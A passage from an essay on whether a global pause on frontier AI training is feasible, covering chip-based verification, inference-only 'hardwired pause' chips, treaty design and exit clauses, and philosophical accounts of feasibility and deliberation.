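The Australian Institute of International Affairs has a more basic worry, that nobody can verify what a frontier model can do or make people forget how to build one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models over a vulnerability, and the company noted that rival systems could already reproduce it. Scher and Thiergart partly agree with the institute, because they think model testing is too immature to verify many important properties. A pause based on chips avoids the problem at first, because inspectors only need to check that nobody is doing a large training run. The problem returns as more efficient training lets permitted runs produce more capable models. The institute's worry is therefore a better argument against a fixed limit lasting decades than against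 stopping large runs now.

### The hardwired pause

If companies could keep running existing models, millions of chips would stay in use during a pause. A reader commenting on *Is a pause enforceable?* notes that this would make monitoring harder, since activity in a data centre would no longer be suspicious. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed changing the chips. Under their "hardwired pause", manufacturers would switch from chips that can train frontier models to chips that can only run models. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The new chips would restrict certain operations that are needed for training but not for running models. Owners would retire their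 older chips as the new ones arrived.

Such chips exist on a small scale. The Canadian company Taalas etches a finished model's weights, the numbers learned in training, permanently into silicon. Its first product carries a version of Meta's Llama with only 8 billion weights, and AI Central's *Hardwired* cautions that the impressive speed figures are the company's own. The chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, but analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* doubt that many customers want hardware tied to one model, because models go out of date quickly. The proposers observe in Mint that a pause would remove much of this objection, because an approved model would stay current for years. It is less clear whether engineers can do the same economically for a frontier model, which is much larger.

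According to the plan, a few governments could stop the production of training chips because so few firms can make the equipment. One ASML lithography machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from Zeiss, a German optics firm, and refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places. China has had the strongest reason to build its own supply chain, since the United States and its allies have cut it off from parts of theirs. According to Fithian, China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components.

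The concentration of the chip supply chain is good evidence that no country could quickly and secretly replace it, but concentration can decline. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a chokepoint's power also depends on existing stocks and on how long rivals need to build new capacity. Governments in the United States, the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are supporting new chip plants. A cheaper way of making chips, which *The Closing Window* (2026) treats as speculative, would weaken control further.

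Controlling a chokepoint also does nothing about chips already sold. In Mint, the proposers concede that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of those chips. Fithian is optimistic about the census because businesses that buy millions of dollars' worth of equipment report it to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. Those records should identify most commercial owners, but they would miss chips hidden by a government, since governments don't file tax returns.

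The proposers claim that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Satellites could probably find a site with a tenth as many. If the number of chips needed for such a run fell threefold each year, in line with the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall tenfold in little more than two years. A run like Astra's might then fit into a site that satellites could miss. This tenfold margin would last ten years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 26% a year.

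This calculation is rough, and several considerations favour the proposers. Astra's chips are probably faster than H100s, which adds some time. A cheat who wanted to get ahead would have to surpass Astra, which would take still more chips that the census had missed and that could not be replaced. The threefold trend also comes from years when companies could run as many large experiments as they could afford, and a pause would take away most of the hardware for these. But nobody has yet seen how fast training efficiency improves during a pause, and the time could be closer to two years than to ten. "A decade or more" is best read as an estimate that assumes efficiency gains would slow sharply.

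The plan has other drawbacks. The companies that own the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it. Scientists who need to train models would have to work in what the proposers call scientific preserves, where several governments could watch them.

### When a state breaks the agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detection but not what should follow it. The draft treaty begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and lets members take stronger steps to disrupt a dangerous project if those fail. This threat might deter a small state but is less convincing against the United States or China. Fithian accepts that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than getting it to agree to one.

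The treaty still needs to include the smaller states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but no one else did, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

If one of the two great powers cheats, the main penalty is that the other starts training again. This penalty works only if the breakout time, the time between a breach and a decisive lead, is long enough. The draft leaves existing chips in place, so a government that expelled the inspectors could turn its data centres back to training quickly. The danger grows if factories keep making chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power would keep growing during a pause that everyone obeyed, so a secret project could close the same gap to the frontier in less time.

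Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the existing chips and the supply chain. They think a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of today's AI. The hardwired pause is a compromise that would gradually shrink the stock of training chips while inference capacity grew. It would be weakest in its first years because the old chips would still be in service.

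### How a pause would end

Hahn complained that nobody has said what would end a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for an answer in earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them has specific criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and ending the whole treaty. They mostly set a fixed term or rules for how a dissatisfied member may leave. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms, ran for 15 years with the option of a five-year extension, and either side could withdraw at six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests.

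Finke proposes a five-year pause, during which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the limit on training. Those conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the pause by two years or let it lapse. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what measures they would need. It doesn't answer Hahn's question, but it makes the organisation responsible for answering it by a deadline. AI companies would also know when the pause might end, and they may spend the fifth year preparing to race.

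A member could also leave at four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a state outside the treaty started to build one, members would have time to respond. Such a clause makes it easier for governments to sign, because they can leave if they change their minds about the danger. But it also lets a determined state abandon the pause without cheating. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under a similar clause in 2002.

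The value of a pause depends partly on how it ends. If companies stockpile chips during the pause, they can use them all at once on the day the limit is lifted. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses for 12 months and catches up afterwards. In its main scenario, a pause at the very start adds 0.028 to the developer's accumulated risk score during the pause and subtracts 0.201 later. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and a pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the developer spends the year holding a more dangerous model. The result assumes that risk rises in proportion to the speed of development. If it rises faster, catching up could make even an early pause harmful.

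### Would governments agree?

So far, neither of the two essential governments wants a pause. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither was worried enough about superintelligence to accept one, and according to Nautilus, both have refused even to slow AI through regulation.

The companies have moved further, though not to a pause. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Anthropic had postponed its next big training run but kept smaller research going. The companies also have a lot of money at stake. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting for years.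 The hardwired pause would reduce their losses because they could keep selling inference, but investors have also paid for growth in capabilities.

Voters may be more willing than their leaders to accept a pause. Finke, citing surveys from 2023 and 2025, considers public support for limiting AI plausible in the United States and Britain, but adds that data from most countries are sparse. Support for a limit is weak evidence of support for a treaty, because people who tell a pollster that AI should slow down might not accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres or a ten-year wait for better models. British and American opinions are also not much of a guide to what the Chinese leadership would sign.

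Some people would object to the policing itself. At a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training, and the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak said that a training ban meant "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). How far he is right depends on where the limit is set. If only very large data centres can break it, inspectors can concentrate on perhaps a thousand sites and leave most citizens alone. The draft's 16-chip rule and its monitoring of researchers would intrude on many more people. Scher and colleagues reply that a race would concentrate power more dangerously than their treaty would. But they admit that if efficiency kept improving, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring those would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Hodak's objection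 therefore becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts.

Most predictions about a treaty are expressed in words rather than numbers. *Who Can Say No?* quotes Amodei as calling the higher forms of global agreement "unlikely". Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the hardwired pause, but that it could change within months if AI-enabled attacks became much worse. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns against ruling out an extraordinary international effort, since political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a scenario, not a forecast, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. None of these sources gives a probability for a treaty, so anyone who says that a pause will "almost certainly" never happen is relying on their own estimate.

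Governments could also start with smaller steps. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms-control talks have often done. The incident hotline that the White House announced in September would fit an early stage. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a simple domestic option, in which the government temporarily requires companies to use all their computing power to run inference for outside customers. These steps would show whether inspectors can do their work before a treaty depends on them, without committing anyone to a global pause.

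### Engineering, political will and what nobody knows

Tracking new chips, securing data centres and designing inference-only hardware are engineering problems, and governments could fund work on all of them without having decided to pause. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that authorities may also need ways to restrict inference, for example to stop existing models from automating AI research. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* calls it an open question whether governments could quickly introduce checks that ordinary chips are running only inference, because its author knows of no prototype that is good enough.

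Signing a treaty, admitting inspectors and punishing a breach depend on political will. A pause also depends on technical instruments, many of which still need years of work, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is too simple when it ends by calling for "the collective will to build" a pause that it presents as within reach. Will and engineering can partly replace each other, since a sufficiently frightened government may accept intrusive inspections that it would refuse today. Neither can make up for a limit so low that inspectors could not find violators.

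The largest unknown is how fast training would become more efficient once companies could no longer experiment freely at scale. That rate determines whether a pause could last two years or ten, and people may learn it only by starting a pause. The number of untraced chips is also unknown, but a census would reduce that uncertainty before anyone stopped training. Outsiders cannot know how small a data centre American and Chinese intelligence agencies can detect, and the agencies have reasons to keep that secret. It is also unclear what evidence of danger would persuade both governments to stop, or whether the same evidence would persuade both.

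## What is the difference between an infeasible policy and an unlikely one?

The argument for leaving a global pause out of debate treats a policy that almost certainly will not happen as infeasible. This follows from the simple probability account of feasibility, which holds that an act is feasible for someone if and only if she is likely enough to do it. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood finds this view in academic work on basic income and on immigration. The account suits people who have to plan. A civil servant drafting next year's budget needs to know which taxes parliament will pass, and it doesn't help her to know that parliament could pass a tax it is certain to reject.

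The standard objection is the philosopher David Estlund's example of the chicken dance. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, applies it to herself. Suppose nothing anyone could do would induce her to dance like a chicken in front of her students. The chance of her doing it is then close to zero, but it seems absurd to call the dance infeasible, because it takes no skill and she could start at any moment. Similarly, Southwood notes that Australia is virtually certain not to invade the tiny state of Tuvalu, although it could.

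If the objection is right, the fact that governments will not pause AI does not show that they can't. Anyone who calls a pause infeasible then needs a different account of feasibility, and philosophers have proposed several.

### Success if they try

In 2007 Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood proposed that an act is feasible if an agent who tried it would have a reasonable probability of success. Southwood illustrates this with two Australian policies. Resettling refugees in Australia instead of holding them offshore is feasible because the government would very probably succeed if it tried, even if it is firmly opposed to trying. Eradicating recreational drugs is infeasible because the government would fail however hard it tried.

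The word "reasonable" excludes luck. Suppose a blindfolded dart player wants to hit the bullseye 100 times in a row. No law of physics forbids this, but trying would hardly help her, so the feat is infeasible. Southwood adds that even if she succeeded, her decision would not have determined the result, because the same decision would almost always fail. People occasionally win lotteries or survive falls from planes, so he concludes that something can happen without having been feasible. Conversely, the chicken dance is feasible but never done.

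It is hard to say how high a probability must be to count as reasonable. Stemplowska assumes 50% for convenience and is open to other figures. Chahboun, in *The reasonability threshold in feasibility as 'conditional probability'*, points out that the right figure seems to depend on the stakes. A one-in-ten chance of surviving a jump from the fifth floor may be good enough for someone whose building is on fire, but not for someone hurrying to catch the last bus. If the threshold depends on the stakes, people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about whether a pause is feasible, even when they agree on its chances. If the threshold is fixed, people should sometimes attempt infeasible things. Chahboun thinks a threshold can be defended despite this dilemma.

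The binary and scalar tests of Gilabert and Lawford-Smith need no such threshold. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes their wording, in which the scalar test, like Brennan and Southwood's account, assumes that the agent tries. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, puts the two tests into formulas. Let O be an outcome, A an action that is open to some agent, and P(O | A) the probability of the outcome given that action. Then:

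- O is feasible in the binary sense if P(O | A) is greater than 0 for at least one action;
- O's degree of feasibility is P(O | A) for whichever action gives O its best chance.

A fruit-pickers' union could almost certainly pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they rot, while a single picker would have at most a tiny chance of doing so. If that chance is above zero, both pass the binary test, but the union's scalar score is far higher. The dart player also passes the binary test, with a scalar score close to zero.

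Lawford-Smith wants the binary test to be weak, so that nobody rules out a very good outcome by mistake. A weak test excludes very little, so she relies mainly on the scalar test and expects people to weigh its score against how desirable and how risky the outcome is. Only a score of zero would be enough on its own to show that an outcome is not worth pursuing.

### Unwilling or unable?

Both versions of this account ignore whether the agent wants to try. Lawford-Smith gives a moral reason: "we don't want to let agents off the moral hook." If reluctance made an act infeasible, and nobody could have a duty to do the infeasible, then a government could escape its duties by refusing firmly enough. Wiens (2014) objects in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* that this argument assumes feasibility limits our duties, which is an open question.

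Stemplowska gives a reason that does not depend on duties. She borrows a distinction between difficulty and cost from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle would be difficult for her but not costly, if she liked the friend. Kissing a frog would be easy but costly, because she would find it disgusting. She thinks feasibility depends on difficulty, not cost. If it depended on cost, kissing her baby daughter would be more feasible for her than kissing a frog, and that confuses feasibility with enthusiasm.

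Some people cannot even bring themselves to try. Southwood imagines Alarice, a world-class concert pianist who never plays "Chopsticks" because she associates it with a terrible childhood experience. If she overcame her aversion and tried, she would easily succeed, so playing it is feasible for her on Brennan and Southwood's account. But she is psychologically unable to decide to play it. Southwood now thinks this case shows that account is wrong, and he has replaced it with one that ties feasibility to what is worth deliberating about. Other philosophers accept that playing the piece is feasible for her.

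Stemplowska uses incentives to distinguish people who are unwilling to act from people who are unable to. She counts an act as feasible for an agent if some conceivable incentive would make the agent likely to do it, even an incentive that nobody could really offer, such as immortality. Most people would do the chicken dance for enough money, and someone who would refuse every real reward might still do it for eternal life. Alarice would refuse to play "Chopsticks" whatever the reward, so playing it is infeasible for her. Hitting the target is also infeasible for the dart player, who would miss even if he badly wanted the prize.

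This handles all three cases, but Stemplowska has to add two qualifications. Most people would not commit murder for any reward, though they are able to, so she also counts an act as feasible if an incentive would have worked had the agent not thought the act wrong. The agent must also be able to know how to perform the act without learning this from the offer of the incentive. A prisoner who doesn't know that pressing a certain stone opens a secret passage cannot feasibly escape that way.

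The one about wrongness is the more doubtful of the two conditions. Southwood asks why a fear should count as an inability when a moral conviction does not. Stemplowska answers that phobias constrain what people can do, whereas convictions express who they are. Southwood suspects that nobody could draw this line correctly without first deciding which acts should fall on each side.

Under the incentives test, most governments that refuse to pause AI are probably unwilling rather than unable to do so. If Amodei was right in 2025 that a really convincing danger could make both superpowers stop, then an effective incentive exists, but neither government has faced it yet.

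People who call a policy infeasible for a particular party or leader often mean only that it is incompatible with that party's or leader's values or aims. Southwood's example is radical gun control for the US Republican Party, which could adopt it, but not while keeping to its core values and hoping to win elections. Similarly, "a pause is infeasible for this president" may mean only that he could not pause and also pursue his aim of winning the race. That is true, but he could change that aim.

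### Resources and costs

Wiens starts from the production possibility frontier, which economists use to show which combinations of goods an economy can produce with its labour, capital and technology. To these inputs he adds every other means of changing the world, including institutions and motivation. On his account, a state of affairs is feasible only if people could bring it about with the resources they have, or with resources they could obtain by converting or investing those.

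On this account, a lack of motivation can make a policy infeasible, just as a lack of money can. But Wiens excludes only the options that people are incapable of choosing, so the chicken dance remains feasible while Alarice's "Chopsticks" does not. He thinks this fits ordinary speech. In 2012 Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, said that it was not feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, because its growth would suffer. Ghosh clearly did not mean that deeper cuts would break the laws of nature. But the example fits Wiens's account poorly, since India could presumably have made deeper cuts and grown more slowly. Ghosh may have meant only that India was unwilling to accept slower growth.

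The dart player is the hardest case for Wiens. She has darts, a board and an arm, so there is a possible course of events in which her existing resources produce 100 bullseyes. Wiens accepts that he has stated only a necessary condition for feasibility, so his account can show that a policy is infeasible but not that one is feasible.

Resources are also limited, and Hamlin stresses that several acts may each be feasible when the whole set is not. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, answers a similar point in Wiens with the example of baking a chocolate cake. Someone who wonders whether he can bake one on Sunday doesn't first check that he could also cook every other dish he likes, so Silva would assess the cake first and the full set of dishes later. That order is sensible for a single act, but some political proposals combine several. Amodei, for example, wants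 to agree on limits with China while restricting its chip supply, and Beijing's reaction suggests that the two may not be feasible together.

Juha Räikkä and others define the feasible as what people can achieve without unacceptable costs. This explains much of what people say in politics, including Ghosh's remark. The definition has the most trouble with a costly policy whose alternatives are worse. A country under invasion may find that both fighting and surrender would be ruinous, so neither would count as feasible, although it will have to do one or the other. Southwood adds that the definition needs one of the other accounts to explain "achieve". He also cites unpublished work with Matthew Lindauer, in which people resisted calling very costly things feasible, but could lose that resistance once the costs were explicit. They may have been using "infeasible" to point out the costs.

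Some objections to a pause, such as lost medical advances or the surveillance people would have to accept, fit the cost account better than any other. These objections are about whether a pause is a good policy. Someone who presents them as reasons why a pause is infeasible avoids comparing them with the dangers of carrying on.

### When the agent is a group

A person can often overcome her own unwillingness, but not other people's, by deciding to act. Lawford-Smith therefore leaves the agent's own motivation out of judgments of feasibility and counts other people's motivation as a soft constraint. On this account, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving North Korea, but not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants while he keeps those restrictions in place.

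The same reasoning has an odd result for a pause that needs both the United States and China. Neither government may cite its own reluctance as a reason the pause is infeasible, but each may cite the other's. Each could be right that its own efforts would probably fail, even though the only obstacle to the pause would be their two refusals.

Asking what the two could do if both tried does not solve this problem, because the difficulty is getting them to try. Stemplowska shows this with an example. If everyone on Earth who is able to touch their nose tried to do so next Tuesday, nearly all of them would succeed. On the conditional account, which judges feasibility by what people would achieve if they tried, the feat is therefore as feasible for three billion people as for three. By the same logic, universal kindness would be a more feasible route to world peace than reforming the United Nations'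 peacekeeping force.

Stemplowska thinks the mass nose-touching is infeasible because the participants have no way to decide on it together, and most would never learn that they were needed. She applies the same idea to Estlund's case of two doctors, Slice and Patch. A patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound, and surgery without stitches would only make the death more painful. Each doctor plans to play golf whatever the other does. She concludes that saving the patient is not feasible for them if neither can reach the other and each has good reason to expect the other to be absent. Many readers will find that hard to accept of two competent surgeons, but she agrees that saving the patient would be feasible if they could communicate.

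Unlike the doctors, governments can communicate, which was in effect Grace's point when she asked whether nobody had the Chinese leader's phone number. But they may still be unable to agree. Southwood takes up an example about the United States and China reaching an agreement on the South China Sea, and argues that if a disagreement is truly intractable, the joint action is infeasible because the parties have no prospect of making a joint decision. This argument is the best philosophical support for calling a pause infeasible, but it requires evidence that no terms would satisfy both sides. A refusal of the terms now on offer is only weak evidence of that.

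Fear can also prevent cooperation between parties who both want it, as in the "Trust" version of the AI race. Wiens observes that decent but cautious agents may be unable to motivate themselves to cooperate when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will cooperate too. He thinks the collapse of international economic cooperation between the world wars was such a case.

It may also be feasible for an outsider to bring about an outcome that depends on somebody else's will. Lawford-Smith distinguishes "it is feasible for Jonathan to run ten kilometres" from "it is feasible that Jonathan run ten kilometres". The second can be true because of Stephanie, who could make him run by threatening to put dairy products in his vegan meals. Salib's proposal that the United States threaten to throttle Chinese AI would put Washington in Stephanie's position. It is uncertain whether the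 threat would work, but people overlook this option when they ask only whether Beijing wants to pause.

### What becomes feasible later

Lawford-Smith points out that someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today but is able to speak it at some later time, because she can enrol in a class now. Gilabert argues for a dynamic approach to feasibility, which considers what people could become able to do as well as what they can do already. Silva, who defends this approach, gives an example from American healthcare of a soft constraint that can shift. The country has the resources for a fairer system, but the hostility of some voters, politicians and interest groups stands in the way. Reformers could reduce that hostility through persuasion and political trades.

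Wiens reaches a similar conclusion by treating institutions and motivation as capital. People can invest some of their current capital in reforming institutions, and the reformed institutions may help them overcome collective action problems later. A census of AI chips or a trial of joint inspections would be such an investment. Two governments that would not sign a pause this year might agree to one of these steps, and sign later because they had learned that they could check on each other.

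This reasoning could make almost anything feasible, since nearly every goal has some imaginable path to it. Lawford-Smith discusses a close analogue of the pause, global carbon neutrality, which would follow if every country took steps it could take now. She grants that the goal is possible but declines to call it feasible, because that would ignore the problem of getting countries to act together. She asks what a particular agent could bring about within a stated period. A campaigner who says that a pause will become feasible should therefore be able to name the next step and who could take it. Each uncertain step also lowers the plan's chance of success. If a pause needs three steps, and each has an even chance once the one before has succeeded, the plan has a one-in-eight chance.

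The length of the pause also matters. Some philosophers hold that an arrangement is feasible only if it would be stable. Wiens disagrees, because a person can balance a spinning top on its point even though a nudge would knock it over. Lawford-Smith includes the duration in the description of the outcome, so a two-year pause and a ten-year pause are separate proposals, and the shorter one may be much more feasible.

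### A global pause on each account

The table applies the accounts to a single outcome, a pause that binds every state able to train frontier models. Stopping only one's own training is far easier. Like the chicken dance, it is something a frontier company could do tomorrow but almost certainly won't. The philosophers wrote about topics such as poverty, borders and climate, so the table's entries extend their definitions to a new case.

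| Account | A company | One great power | All the necessary states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probability | Infeasible | Infeasible while governments stay opposed | Infeasible while governments stay opposed |
| Success if they try | Infeasible | Depends on how the others would respond | Feasible, but only because the account assumes that all of them try |
| Binary and scalar tests | Passes the binary test with a tiny score | Passes, with a low or middling score | Passes, with a high score on the same assumption |
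| Available resources | Infeasible | Depends on whether it can motivate the others | Not ruled out, unless the governments are incapable of agreeing |
| Acceptable cost | Infeasible | Depends on the others, and on the value of its lead | Depends on the value of what everyone would forgo |
| Incentives | Infeasible | Depends on what it can offer or threaten | Feasible if some incentive would move every government |

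The simple probability account is the only one on which a low chance is enough to make a pause infeasible for all three agents, and the chicken dance example is a good reason to reject it. On the other accounts, whether a pause is feasible depends on the agent. Silva, writing about healthcare, explains that this is because the resources that matter are those of the agent in question. A US senator who wants a reform to pass can vote for it, while a campaigner has to spend years persuading senators and voters.

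Amodei's statement in November that pausing is "infeasible" is therefore quite plausible if he meant that Anthropic could not bring about a global pause. But he was proposing legislation, and the American government, unlike Anthropic, can negotiate with China, offer to admit inspectors, restrict the supply of chips and order American companies to stop. For the government, a global pause is unlikely at present, but no one has shown that it is infeasible, because nobody knows how China would respond to a serious attempt.

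## Is it pointless to deliberate about what cannot be done?

Suppose someone did show that the American government cannot bring about a global pause. To conclude that it should not even consider one, they would still need the premise that it is pointless to deliberate about an infeasible policy. Southwood gave the best defence of that premise in 2022. He thinks that people who deliberate about something infeasible are making a mistake even if they have plenty of time, much like a parliament trying to legislate for another country.

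Southwood's defence starts from the way people use claims about feasibility. He imagines recovering from a surfing accident and wondering whether to surf again. His enjoyment is a reason to surf and the danger is a reason not to, but it would be odd to count his ability to surf as a further reason in favour. His ability determines whether he has a decision to make, not how he should decide. Southwood calls this role "option-fixing" and contrasts it with the "option-adjudicating" role of reasons such as enjoyment and danger. *Feasibility as a constraint on ‘ought all-things-considered’* gives a darker version, in which the accident has left him paralysed. He would not weigh his paralysis against the pleasures of surfing, because even asking whether to surf would be a mistake. If he is right, a cabinet paper should not list "it can't be done" among the drawbacks of a pause, next to lost medical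 advances. A pause that cannot be done does not belong in the paper at all, and if it can be done, the drawback must be something else.

Other considerations can also take an option off the list. A father should not even ask himself whether to leave his screaming toddler behind in the supermarket, because that would be heinous. A couple who have decided to spend their holiday in France need not consider a house in Tuscany. But the father could leave the child, and the couple could change their minds. Southwood thinks infeasibility excludes options differently, by limiting what he calls our domain of deliberative jurisdiction. By analogy, Australia can validly require moped riders on its own roads to hold a licence, even if the law is foolish, but it cannot validly require skateboarders in New Zealand to wear helmets, even if that would be wise.

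The limits of this jurisdiction depend on what deliberation is for. People deliberate, Southwood argues, in order to determine how they will act by deciding how to act. Some acts defeat that aim:

- acts that the agent cannot perform at all, such as rescuing miners who are already dead;
- acts that the agent cannot decide to perform, as the pianist Alarice cannot decide to play "Chopsticks";
- acts that would succeed only by a fluke, such as hitting the bullseye 100 times in a row blindfolded.

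If people cannot eliminate poverty, it is a mistake for them to decide to eliminate it, and just as much a mistake to decide not to, because neither decision would achieve anything.

This account is attractive in politics because it could let people list the options without first settling their disagreements about values. A progressive and a conservative who will never agree on whether an immigration policy is good may still agree on whether the government could adopt it.

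### Which acts lie outside deliberation?

Southwood's account excludes far fewer policies than someone who says "it will never happen" would like. A reliable friend has told Southwood that he would find the novels of Alain Robbe-Grillet insufferably dull, so he is virtually certain never to read them all. Deliberating about reading them might be silly, perhaps even irrational, since he knows how it will end. But reading them is within his jurisdiction, because he could decide to do it and would probably succeed if he did. By the same reasoning, a president who is virtually certain not to offer China a mutual pause can still deliberate about offering one. To exclude the offer, someone would have to show that the president is as incapable of deciding to make it as Alarice is of deciding to play "Chopsticks". Fear of losing votes or looking weak does not usually make a president incapable in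 that way.

Estlund (2020), in *Replies to critics*, doubts that we can tell what people are able to do from what it makes sense for them to deliberate about. His example is Bill, who is too lazy to bring himself to take his rubbish to the kerb. It probably makes no sense for Bill to deliberate about it, since he knows he won't do it. But Estlund also knows that he will never dance like a chicken while giving a talk, so by the same reasoning he has no cause to deliberate about that, though he could easily do it. Estlund was answering Stemplowska, who had borrowed the idea from Southwood. Southwood can reply that an act may be silly to deliberate about without lying outside deliberation, as with the novels. However, Estlund's objection works against the everyday version of the premise, because people who call a deliberation pointless often mean only that they already know they won't do the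 thing, perhaps because they don't want to.

Southwood also rejects "political possibility" as a test because it is too strict. People may call it politically impossible for a government to abandon a key election promise, but ministers can still deliberate about doing so. Logical and physical possibility are too lax. No law of physics prevents Tuvalu from resolving the Israeli-Palestinian conflict on its own, but its government would be mistaken to deliberate about doing so. Whether an option has serious downsides is the wrong kind of test. If a communist utopia would require massive violations of human rights, perhaps there is a moral reason why nobody ought to consider creating one.

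Southwood leaves open how likely success must be once someone decides on an act. He allows that the required chance may vary with the stakes, as it seems to for someone deciding whether to jump from a burning building.

The most important limit on Southwood's argument is that it concerns only practical deliberation, by which he means reflective decision-making, where people weigh considerations to make a decision, typically about their own present or future conduct. Forming a belief about what will happen, or about what another person ought to do, is not deliberation in this sense. His argument therefore applies directly to a cabinet or a treaty conference choosing between options. It does not apply to engineers investigating whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre, or to citizens arguing about whether the great powers are behaving wrongly.

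Advocates are a less obvious case. In Southwood's *Does “Ought” Imply “Feasible?”*, Bill has a neighbour, Sheila, who can decide how to advise him, or whether to make him stop dumping his rubbish, but cannot decide for him what he is to do. A campaigner is in the same position with a government. She may even advise something that the government cannot bring itself to do. Southwood suggests that someone unmoved by his own sense of duty may still act when he learns that somebody else thinks he ought to. In 2022 he added that such advice is not odd if it comes with a fallback. A campaigner can tell a government to negotiate a pause and, if it refuses, at least to pay for research on inspections.

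### Carey on feasibility within deliberation

Even a body that has to decide uses feasibility judgments for more than choosing which options to consider. Carey accepts that one function of these judgments is to separate options that deserve deliberation from those that do not, but he denies that this is their only function. When two proposals are equally good, people treat one's greater chance of success as a reason to choose it. Feasibility then counts in the choice itself, which Southwood's account does not allow.

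Carey gives the example of a group campaigning to abolish capital punishment. Suppose the campaigners know that few voters will respond to an appeal to human dignity, but that many will respond to figures on what executions cost. It would be irresponsible to ignore this when planning the campaign. The voters could vote for abolition out of respect for human dignity, and the campaigners may blame them for not doing so. But the campaigners cannot make them do it, so they need to predict what voters will do. For this purpose, Carey recommends the simple probability account, on which unwillingness lowers feasibility as much as any other obstacle does. The chicken dance example is no objection to using the account this way, because any plan that relies on someone doing the dance will probably fail.

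Predictions can also help people plan their own conduct. Someone who knows she tends to give up exercise programmes may recruit a friend to train with her. Similarly, a government that doubts whether its successors would keep a pause could write the commitment into law before signing.

Carey and Southwood disagree about another function, blame. Southwood observes that people criticise others for failing to do what was infeasible at the time, for instance when those others had negligently made it infeasible. He concludes that feasibility does not determine who deserves criticism. Carey replies that people blame the negligent person because the act was feasible for her earlier. His explanation seems right for most such cases. If a government declines to develop inspection methods now, and in five years cannot join a pause because it has none, it will have an excuse for not joining but not for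 its earlier decision.

Carey also finds a use for feasibility in comparisons with precedents, where calling a proposal feasible may mean that it is similar enough to something that has succeeded elsewhere. People who cite the American and Soviet missile inspections in support of a pause are making this kind of judgment, and a critic can answer that data centres are too different from missile sites.

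Southwood could respond that these are all estimates of likelihood, which Carey has merely called feasibility. Their disagreement is partly about that word. Southwood considers the suggestion that people should stop using it, since those who call something infeasible may mean that its costs are unacceptable, that it is physically impossible, or that it is too unlikely to be worth thinking about. He wants to keep the word because they all use it to rule things out of deliberation. Carey thinks speakers need only make clear which judgment they are making.

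For the global pause, their difference matters less than what they share. Both would agree that there is no point in deliberating about an act that no decision could bring about, and neither thinks that a government's reluctance is enough to exclude a policy. Carey allows that some possible plans are too unlikely to deserve deliberation, such as winning the lottery to pay for a political campaign. In less extreme cases, he would weigh a low chance of success against the policy's value. He also warns that pessimistic predictions can steer people towards a lesser goal and, once they have committed to it, make the better one harder to reach. He thinks this danger is particularly great for unprecedented policies, because people can easily overrate their ability to predict them.

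### Does "ought" imply "feasible"?

Some people who would exclude a pause from debate argue that an agent ought to do something only if it is feasible for them. If a pause is infeasible, they say, then nobody ought to pause, and there is nothing to discuss. Even if the principle is true and nobody ought to pause, it does not follow that there is nothing to discuss. Southwood points out that people may deliberate about giving all their money to Oxfam whether or not they have a duty to.

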